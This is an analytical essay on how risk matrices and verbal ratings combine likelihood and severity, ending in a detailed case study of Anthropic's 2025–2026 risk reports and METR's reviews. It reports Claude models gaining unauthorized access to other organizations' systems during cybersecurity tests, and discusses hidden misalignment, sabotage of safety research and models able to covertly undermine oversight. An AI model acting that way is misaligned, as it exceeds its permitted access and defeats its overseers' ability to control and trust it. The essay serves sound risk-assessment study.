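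Two assessors can agree on the evidence and on every rating they enter, yet report levels anywhere from Moderate to Very High because they use different rules to combine the ratings. NIST requires organizations to state their rule, so a reader can trace the difference. It says the choice of rule depends on an organization's attitude to risk, so a cautious organization reports a higher likelihood than a less cautious one with the same information. It would be clearer to estimate the likelihood first and apply caution when deciding how to respond.

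A similar choice arises for events that have never happened. NIST describes approaches that range from assuming the worst case, that the event is certain to happen in the foreseeable future, to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. An unprecedented catastrophe with Very High impact is a Very High risk under the first assumption and a Moderate risk under the second.

The Very Low likelihood column of the risk table matters most for frontier AI. An event with Very Low likelihood and Very High impact is a Low risk, which NIST describes as one that could have a "limited" adverse effect. A highly unlikely national disaster therefore gets the same level and description as a minor fault that is somewhat likely.

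NIST also warns that several Moderate risks can together amount to a higher level of risk, so an organization can't conclude that it is safe just because no single risk on its list is High.

### AI frameworks that combine the two openly

Most AI developers don't use a matrix to combine likelihood and severity. Their capability thresholds assume a single level of severity in advance, and the frameworks use the model's capability in place of likelihood. Developers therefore don't need a rule for combining the two until someone has to judge the residual risk, which OpenAI's committee does without a scale.

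Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, only those of NVIDIA, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver have no capability thresholds. NVIDIA's has an explicit formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and "observability":

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

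| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability, 1 | High probability, 4 |
| Duration | Transient, 0.5 | Permanent, 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative, 0.5 | Instantaneous, 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable, 0.5 | Latent faults, 2 |
| Predictability | Localized, 0.5 | Random, 2 |

Severity here means how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives, and the formula doesn't include the number of people harmed. If the other factors are equal, it therefore rates a fault that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's photograph as a larger risk than a pandemic that builds up gradually and kills millions. The deletion scores 2 + 2 = 4 for severity, while the pandemic scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 because death is permanent but the onset is slow.

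NVIDIA partly makes up for this with a preliminary rating from MR1 to MR5, which it relates to the greatest harm it would permit. An assessor rates the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, then takes the highest of the three ratings. A text generator intended for defence is MR4 because of its use, although text generation alone would be MR2. Any frontier model is MR5, and an independent committee must approve its detailed assessment. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that it was not developing a frontier model. Taking the highest rating keeps a low rating on one criterion from offsetting a high rating on another, but a model that is MR4 on all three criteria gets the same rating as one that is MR4 on only one.

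How hazards rank also depends on the numbers assigned to each term in the formula. If "high probability" means 1 in 10 and "very low probability" means 1 in 10,000, the first is a thousand times as frequent as the second, but its frequency score is only four times as high. A very improbable hazard with the maximum 4 for both severity and observability scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A highly probable one with 2 for each also scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. If NVIDIA had scored frequency as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the highly probable hazard would have scored 4,000 and the very improbable one would still have scored 16.

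Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that "the exact quantity of each individual risk does not provide much insight" and value the scores for comparing models and types of risk. But the choice of numbers affects those comparisons. Their template for recording an analysis also gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of the published values produces. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The 49 may only be a placeholder, but an engineer who copied it would be recording an invalid score.

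Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, rates likelihood and severity separately for four harms but gives no rule for combining them (Cohere, 2025). The last two columns of the table below show the combined levels under two possible rules, treating Cohere's "Medium" as NIST's "Moderate".

| Harm | Likelihood, per Cohere | Severity, per Cohere | Level by NIST's risk table | Level by the higher word |
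|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory summaries of job applications | High | High | High | High |
| Insecure code | Medium to High | Medium to High | Moderate to High | Medium to High |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very High | Moderate | Very High |
| Code for malware | Low | High to Very High | Low to Moderate | High to Very High |

Discrimination ranks first under NIST's table, while child sexual abuse material ranks first under the other rule. Cohere presents its ratings as illustrative and limits them to business settings, where employers control what staff may do with a model. It says a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. The lack of a rule for combining likelihood and severity has little practical effect at Cohere because the company bases release decisions on whether a new model performs significantly worse in tests than its predecessors.

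The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which has green, yellow and red zones, also uses both likelihood and severity. The laboratory's project page, AI45Lab, lists scales for the two among the framework's main elements, as a way to help teams set priorities consistently. Consistency depends as much on the rule for combining the scales as on the scales themselves.

### Cox's tests

Cox compared the levels in a matrix with the quantity they are supposed to represent, which he took to be likelihood multiplied by severity. The two can rank accidents differently. Suppose a matrix separates likelihoods above and below 1% and has a severity band from 100 to 10,000 deaths. Accident A has a 2% chance of killing 200 people, for an expected toll of 4 deaths. Accident B has a 0.9% chance of killing 9,000, for an expected toll of 81. Both are in the same severity band, but A is in the higher likelihood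 band, so the matrix ranks A above B even though B's expected toll is about twenty times as large.

No matrix with a few broad categories can avoid every such reversal, so Cox proposed three weaker conditions. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, summarizes them.

Weak consistency requires every risk in the highest category (red) to be quantitatively larger than every risk in the lowest (green). Betweenness means a small change in likelihood or severity should not move a risk straight from green to red. Consistent colouring means risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible.

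These requirements rule out many matrices. Accidents A and B are in neighbouring cells. If A's cell were red and B's green, a red risk would be smaller than a green one, which breaks weak consistency. This can happen wherever two cells share an edge, because one risk can be near the bottom of its severity band and the other near the top. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, and a matrix needs at least one colour between them.

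Under Cox's weak consistency condition, an event in a likelihood band that reaches down to zero can also never be red, however many people it would kill. For example, a band labelled "under 1%" puts an event with a 0.9% chance of killing a million people in the same cell as an event with a 1 in a trillion chance of killing the same number. The expected toll is 9,000 deaths for the first event and one-millionth of a death for the second. If that cell were red, it would contain risks far smaller than many green ones. Britain's "remote chance" and the IPCC's "very unlikely", on its 2010 scale, are both bands that reach down to zero.

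Together, the three conditions leave few ways to colour a matrix. For example, a matrix might have three levels of likelihood and three of severity, on evenly divided scales from 0 to 1. Consistent colouring makes the whole lowest row and the whole lowest column green, because they contain the same very small risks as the cell where likelihood and severity are both lowest. Only the cell where both are highest can be red, because every other remaining cell touches a green one. The matrix therefore has five green cells, three yellow and one red. A user who wanted finer warnings would have to add categories, which would make it more work to estimate where each risk belongs.

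NIST's risk table is weakly consistent if its scores stand for real quantities, because the product of the two scores, divided by 100, is at least 76.8 for every Very High risk and at most 4 for every Very Low one. The levels in between overlap a great deal. Scores of 20 for likelihood and 95 for impact give a Low risk with a product of 19, while scores of 21 and 21 give a Moderate risk with a product of 4.4. Scores of 100 and 79 also give a Moderate risk, although their product of 79 is slightly higher than the 76.8 of a Very High risk with scores of 80 and 96. NIST does not claim that its levels follow this product, but readers will reasonably assume that a Very High risk is larger than a Moderate one.

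### When a coin would do better

Matrices perform worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Eight to Late (2009) reports Cox's finding that a random ranking can then be more accurate than the matrix, which makes the matrix's ratings "worse than useless".

A risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance, even with only four cells. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are in the lower half, medium if only one is, and high if neither is. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk on a list, and that risks are compared by the product of the two. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is low, with a product of 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 is medium, with a product of 0.035. Every low risk on this list has a product above 0.125,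 and every medium risk has one below it. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a low and a medium risk wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right.

Eight to Late overstates the result by suggesting that any negative correlation is enough to make a matrix misleading. If likelihood and severity always added up to 1 in the same matrix, every risk would be medium (apart from one exactly at the centre), and the matrix would be uninformative but not misleading. How badly the matrix performs depends on where the risks lie relative to the cuts.

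Still, Eight to Late is right that the pattern is common. Minor accidents usually happen more often than disasters, partly because people work harder to prevent disasters. Cohere's short list partly fits the pattern, since the two harms it considers least likely are also the most severe. If a developer listed everything from wrong answers to engineered pandemics, the negative correlation between likelihood and severity would be much stronger. Before relying on a matrix for such a list, the developer should at least check a few pairs of risks against rough estimates of expected loss.

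### Where to put the cuts

The result for accidents A and B depended on the choice of two boundaries. If the likelihood band ran from 0.5% to 5% instead, the two accidents would share a cell and get the same level. If the matrix also divided severity at 1,000 deaths, B would fall in a higher severity band and rank above A. With the same estimates, A can therefore rank above B, below B or equal to it.

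JPT points out that there is no scientific method for choosing these ranges, so many engineers use the ones in their company's guidance. It also reports that most of the published papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently. In some, certain red cells were less risky than certain yellow ones. Those engineers had decades of accident data from an established industry. An AI company drawing up its first matrix has neither such data nor inherited ranges, and could choose boundaries that suit the models it already plans to release. It could allay suspicion of this by publishing the boundaries before it assesses a model.

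### Better categories and more modest uses

One remedy is to make every band span the same ratio, such as a factor of ten. Likelihood bands might run from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%, and severity bands from 100 to 1,000 deaths and from 1,000 to 10,000. An assessor can then number the bands and add the numbers, because multiplying quantities adds their logarithms. Adding ordinary ordinal levels isn't legitimate. If likelihood band *i* runs from 10^*i* to 10^(*i*+1) and severity band *j* from 10^*j* to 10^(*j*+1), the expected loss lies between 10^(*i*+*j*) and 10^(*i*+*j*+2).

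This limits the errors. Two risks whose sums differ by two or more are always in the right order. If the sums differ by one, the order can be wrong, but the risk with the lower level is never more than ten times the size of the other. Risks with the same level can still differ widely. Accident A has a probability of 1% to 10% and a toll of 100 to 1,000 deaths, while B has a probability of 0.1% to 1% and a toll of 1,000 to 10,000. Both bands give an expected toll between 1 and 100, so A and B get the same level. The matrix no longer ranks them in the wrong order, but it still doesn't show the twentyfold difference between them.

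Logarithmic bands need estimates that are accurate to within about a factor of ten. A developer that can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 could mark every cell that its uncertainty covers. The lowest band also needs a lower limit above zero, because otherwise everything Cox proved about bands that reach zero still applies.

Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them because they keep workshop participants on track, present complicated data concisely and promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also warns that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. His defence is convincing for a meeting, where participants can ask each other what they meant by "unlikely", but less so for a published safety report, whose readers get the level without the discussion.

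A matrix could also be used to select risks for detailed study. Reversals among the selected risks then do little harm, because the study will correct them. Wrongly excluding a risk matters more, and a table like NIST's rates a highly unlikely catastrophe Low, so it could be among the first excluded. A screen for frontier AI should therefore keep every risk in the top severity category, whatever its likelihood. Capability thresholds already work roughly this way.

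### When a loss is irreversible

Cox's criticisms depend on expected loss being the right measure of a risk. It usually is for harms that happen often and from which people recover. An insurer that covers thousands of ships, for example, can average its losses over the years. But averaging doesn't work for a loss that would end the insurer, or humanity, because there would be no later years to offset it.

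Suppose a population of one million faces one of two dangers. The first kills 1% of the people every year, and births replace them within the year. The second has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Both cause 10,000 expected deaths in the first year, so a matrix based on expected deaths would give them the same level. After a century, a population facing the first danger would still number one million, while one facing the second would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of still existing.

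Counting deaths over the whole century makes the comparison worse. The first danger kills one million people in total. The second has an expected toll of about 634,000, because a population can only die out once. By this measure, the second danger is smaller, even though it probably ends the population.

A defender of expected loss can reply that the severity estimate should include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. That corrects the ranking in the example, but it makes the result depend on how much weight an assessor gives to future people. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all of today's roughly 8 billion people has an expected loss of 800 lives. If the assessor also counts a trillion future people, the expected loss rises to about 100,800. Two assessors with the same test results and the same probability could then put the risk in very different categories because they disagree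 about ethics.

Existing schemes give irreversibility little weight. NIST's impact scale has no category above "multiple severe or catastrophic adverse effects", so the failure of several companies and the end of a nation could both be rated Very High. Simkin and colleagues, unusually, do score permanence, but a permanent harm scores at most two and a half times as much as an otherwise identical transient one. A rapid, permanent harm gets the same severity score, 3, as an instantaneous, intermittent one.

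A developer can avoid assigning a loss to an irreversible outcome by setting a maximum probability for it, and use expected loss only to compare recoverable harms. In a risk matrix, every cell in the irreversible column above that maximum would be red. This avoids Cox's objection to red cells that extend down to zero probability, as long as a boundary between likelihood bands falls at the maximum. If the maximum were 1 in 10 million a year, NIST's scale would be far too coarse, because its lowest level for accidents covers everything that happens less than once every ten years.

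## Anthropic's risk reports as a worked case

Anthropic combines likelihood and severity without a risk matrix. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it breaks the risk from misaligned models into factors, rates most of them in words, and arrives at an overall level of "low". It had rated nearly the same risk "very low" in October 2025, so outsiders can see how one verbal rating changed over a period that included several new models and some unwelcome discoveries.

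### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced the first assessment as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own policy. In the assessment, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The rating didn't cover attacks driven mainly by people's harmful intentions.

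Anthropic gave three main reasons. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Monitoring added some protection. The company warned that weakening any one of these factors could increase the risk substantially.

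The rating was out of date almost immediately. Anthropic published it on 28 October 2025, but it relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August and didn't cover two newer models the company had by then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". One of the reasons for the earlier rating had weakened, since Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though it was not fully reliable. Anthropic now put more weight on the model's lack of coherent dangerous goals and its inability to hide such goals from the company's tests. Sabotage was also the first threat in the broader Risk Report that Anthropic published that month.

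On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company now called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted by the blogger harshitrathod (2026). The risk had risen within the same level. Because "very low" had no upper limit, nobody outside the company could tell how close the risk was to the next level.

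Two months later, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low". The word "remains" is puzzling, because the April rating was "very low". Anthropic may have used "low" loosely. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", which would have looked like no change to someone who had read only the June card.

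| Date | Models | Rating | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible | First rating |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | A more capable model |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A rise within the level |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Remains" low | New routes to harm after general release |
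| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low | Cybersecurity incidents |

Anthropic's definition of sabotage also changed. In February, it included harm that a model caused inadvertently, for example through an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. The August definition excludes honest mistakes, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August "low" therefore covers fewer kinds of event than the February "very low", so the risk may have risen by more than the change of words suggests. thezvi objects to the exclusion because most of the harm he saw in the events behind the Hugging Face break-in was incidental.

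### What the words mean

Anthropic's pilot and Opus 4.6 reports both state a rating of "very low" without defining the term. thezvi, who worked through the 186-page August report, doesn't think "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition, and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

Anthropic used the terms loosely in the pilot's summary. It described several separate threats as having "low levels of absolute risk" but called the overall risk very low. The overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one of those threats, so "low" and "very low" can't have been distinct levels.

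In 2025, Anthropic said that it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. In August 2026, it said much the same about automated research. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but it doesn't rule out publishing a range.

The Opus 4.6 report does anchor two of its terms in another way, by tying them to conditions that assessors inside the company can observe. Anthropic would consider the harm "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed all their work. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Assessors could therefore agree on which case is closer. But Opus 4.6 fell somewhere between the two, and Anthropic gave no term for that range.

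Anthropic's models have since moved towards the second case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The list includes the statement that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

The August report uses both numbers and likelihood words to discuss the risk of new biological weapons. Anthropic considers a three-step sequence in which a well-resourced group tries to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, succeeds, and then releases it deliberately or accidentally. The company calls each step "plausible but unlikely" and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". According to thezvi's summary of the estimates, each group has a 1 to 10% chance of trying, each attempt has a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a successful group has a 5 to 20% chance per decade of releasing the weapon.

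For one group, the product runs from 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000, to 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 in 500. The overall estimates that thezvi reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the figures for one group, so the calculation seems to assume about ten groups that make one attempt each.

"Unlikely" in this passage therefore means a probability of 1 to 20%. An American intelligence analyst would use "almost no chance" or "very unlikely" for that range. If Anthropic uses its words the same way when it writes about misalignment, readers who apply the American bands will infer higher probabilities than the company intends.

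thezvi considers the estimates too low, especially for accidental release. He also distrusts the use of 1 in 50 as a high-end figure when the model behind it is so uncertain.

### How the August argument works

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Anthropic defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after mitigation. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

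Anthropic first sets aside two parts of the risk. It rates the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and it argues that its list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient. These routes include sabotage of safety research and poor decisions by a government that relies on the model.

Anthropic then divides the remaining risk into known misalignment, which it has reason to believe exists, and two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind *i*, the risk is the product of three factors, and the total is the sum:

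*R* = Σ *P*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ

*P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table shows the ratings in Anthropic's claims (Anthropic).

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
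| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm: low | Rated together with probability: low | Likely |

thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition and doubts that it helps when nobody can measure the factors. It does at least make a gap visible. Anthropic gives no separate rating for the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause. A model with dangerous hidden aims in all its work could probably do far more damage than one with occasional lapses, so the missing factor may be the largest in the table.

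The "very unlikely" in the second row rests on four weaker claims. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with adversarial training, "somewhat unlikely" given the training processes it actually used, and "unlikely" given its tests of the finished models.

Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor starts at even odds and each line of evidence alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are (3/7)⁴, or about 0.034, a probability of about 3%.

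The four lines of evidence aren't fully independent, because they all depend to some extent on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. If a model did have that ability, a clean record and good test results would be much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first claim is false, and that the four lines of evidence are worthless if it is. The probability of misalignment then becomes 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 8%, and more than half of that comes from the case where the first claim is false. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

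### Putting numbers on the words

Suppose Anthropic had called unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" to occur and "likely" to be mitigated, using the words as official scales define them. An assessor would calculate the chance that the misalignment occurs and safeguards fail by multiplying the probabilities of the two events. The ranges below use the US intelligence community's scale (ICD 203) and the IPCC's 2010 scale.

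| Scale | Misalignment occurs | Safeguards fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | 5–20% | 20–45% | 1–9% |
| IPCC, 2010 | 0–10% | 0–34% | 0–3.4% |

Anthropic describes mitigation in this case as "somewhat likely", a term that neither scale defines. If it means roughly even odds (45 to 55%), the American range rises to between 2 and 11%. None of these ranges comes from Anthropic, and its estimates for biological weapons suggest that it may have smaller probabilities in mind.

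Anthropic says that misaligned actions raise the risk of later harm, so the American range of 1 to 9% has to be multiplied by the size of that increase to get the added chance of a catastrophe. If unmitigated misalignment raised the chance of a later catastrophe by one percentage point, the added chance would be between 0.01% and 0.09%. If it raised the chance by 50 points, the added chance would be between 0.5% and 4.5%. Most people would be reluctant to call the second range "very low", and the two ranges differ only in the factor that Anthropic left unrated.

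The calculation is also wrong if an assessor assumes normal detection when estimating the share of harm prevented. Misalignment belongs in the unknown category because Anthropic hasn't detected it. thezvi rejects "somewhat likely", arguing that a company that has missed pervasive misalignment probably hasn't mitigated it either. If safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm in such a case, the American range would be 4 to 16%.

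Anthropic's answer again relies partly on the first claim, since a model that is bad at covert action might be caught when it tried to do harm, even if nobody had noticed its aims beforehand. But the company relies little on mitigation here and mainly argues that the misalignment is unlikely.

### Why the arguments said one thing and the rating another

Anthropic concluded that its claims "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" for misalignment risk. But it assessed the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

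Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

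These incidents matter for the rating because much of Anthropic's argument depends on not having seen signs of severe misalignment. Suppose a model initially has a 10% chance of having a severe hidden flaw. If the company would notice such a flaw 95% of the time, seeing nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would notice only 70% of the time, the chance is still about 3%. Learning that it misses things can therefore give the company reason to raise the rating, even if the model hasn't changed. thezvi makes the same point more bluntly, noting that Anthropic overlooked the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

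The fourth incident also affects how much weight the February rating deserves. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" partly because it had seen no warning signs in earlier models, but its files already contained an unread record of an incident with an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff might have chosen the same words even if they had found it. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to Calvin's list in thezvi.

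Anthropic describes the move to "low" as an abundance of caution, but doubt about the arguments for low risk should raise the estimate even if the assessor only wants accuracy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the arguments are sound and the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that they are flawed and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times what the arguments alone imply.

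A simpler reason is also that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than that. thezvi therefore disputes that the arguments ever supported "very low" for the overall risk. Anthropic could consistently reply that "very low" applied only to the naturally arising misalignment that the formula covers, but then the overall rating should have been "low" even without the incidents.

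thezvi would go further and is inclined to call the risk "medium". METR came down on Anthropic's side about the level, at least according to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which describes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. One set of arguments has thus led careful people to "very low", "low" and "medium". They disagree partly about the evidence, and without definitions it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement is only about the words.

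METR's agreement is a limited outside check. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

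Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the report with access to internal documents. According to a Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the review was mostly favourable about the report's candour, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Mythos 5 was one of the two models under assessment, so its praise is weak evidence of the report's candour. Its objections are more useful because staff with access to the same documents can check them.

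### The rating that changed after the fact

Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons was also "very low". In August the company revised that rating to "low" after finding that an important safeguard hadn't been working on part of its traffic.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off on platforms where contractors rate and correct the models' answers, because of a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this lapse more serious than the misalignment rating, which had dominated the news coverage.

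After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as suspicious, or about nine per million. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and staff read 62 closely. The company found no clear malicious use, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*. This finding is reassuring about what happened, but it depends on how well one model can recognize attempts at misuse in text.

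The February rating was for residual risk, so it depended on the safeguards as well as the models. Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Two careful reviewers with the February evidence could have agreed on "very low" and both been wrong, because the evidence omitted a failure that nobody had noticed. Anthropic now thinks other unknown problems of this kind are more likely than it had assumed. A residual-risk rating should include some allowance for them from the start.

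The same doubt applies to the April rating, issued in the month the gap came to light. harshitrathod quotes Anthropic as calling the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible" for known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic rated the risk "low with substantial uncertainty", unchanged from February. The novel-weapons rating is one of the few in the series that state likelihood and confidence separately.

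Using the same few words for every threat makes the ratings easy to mix up. The Russian article attributes the change in the misalignment rating to the classifier gap, but Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents. Two ratings had moved from "very low" to "low" in the same document for different reasons, one of them retroactively. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) correctly separates the two changes and calls the second "quiet".

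### METR and automated research

METR looked most closely at Anthropic's rating for automated research. The danger is that AI could speed up research, including AI research, more than society can cope with. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had also seen material that Anthropic didn't publish. Its criticism concerns the support for the "very low" rating and is not a finding that the risk was higher. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version in May, with an account of the differences.

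In August, Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence than before. Its models still couldn't replace all its research scientists and engineers, which would be one way to meet its threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, one test behind this judgment measures how often a model finds the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those Mythos Preview can solve reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

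That figure gives assessors something they can agree on, unlike the word "low", but it is still Anthropic's guess about what a replacement would score. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests have saturated, so it has fewer measurements left to support the rating.

Accounts of the rating's history conflict. According to ai.rud.is, automated research "stays at" low, while METR gives the February conclusion as very low. Both can be right only if Anthropic changed the rating in between. A published log of every rating, with its date and the models it covers, would quickly settle such questions.

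METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models had been low on 15 July, the date up to which the August report applies, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR had much better access than in its October review of the misalignment section, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

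METR's two judgments are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, as a possible early warning. Anthropic worries most about a far larger transition, equivalent to scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. A company could therefore cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. That determination also covered future models, so it doesn't settle whether METR was right about July.

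## From a tier to a deployment decision

When Anthropic found in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, the finding did not automatically require it to hold back a model. Since February 2026, no threshold in Anthropic's policy has stopped a release by itself. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High must have safeguards before deployment. A tier's practical effect therefore depends on its decision rule, which specifies the evidence the developer considers, the test it applies and the action it must then take.

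A tier without such a rule has little use. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium in 2025 because the two levels "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework.

### The rules side by side

The table sets out the rules of three developers and of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | Input | Test | Action | Undefined term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Capability rating and a report on safeguards | Do the safeguards make the risk of severe harm small enough? | Deploy if so; otherwise improve the safeguards or change the deployment | "Sufficiently minimize" |
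| OpenAI, Critical | The same, during development | The same | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level | "Critical standard" |
| Meta, High | Risk before and after mitigation | Do mitigations bring the risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model? | Deploy only if so | "Substantially contribute" |
| Meta, Critical | The same | The same for deployment; a separate test for development | Deploy or develop only if the model passes | "Acceptable levels" |
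| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report | Do the benefits justify the risks? | The chief executive and a responsible officer decide | "Justified" |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk estimates and the company's own tiers | Is the risk acceptable, with a safety margin? | Proceed only if so; otherwise mitigate, restrict or withhold | "Acceptable" |

OpenAI's requirements for the same tier vary by risk category. A model rated High in biology needs security against theft, and safeguards against misuse before the public can use it. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs the same protections, and OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls.

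To decide whether safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a minimum acceptable result. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the model's capability, the harm it could cause, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.

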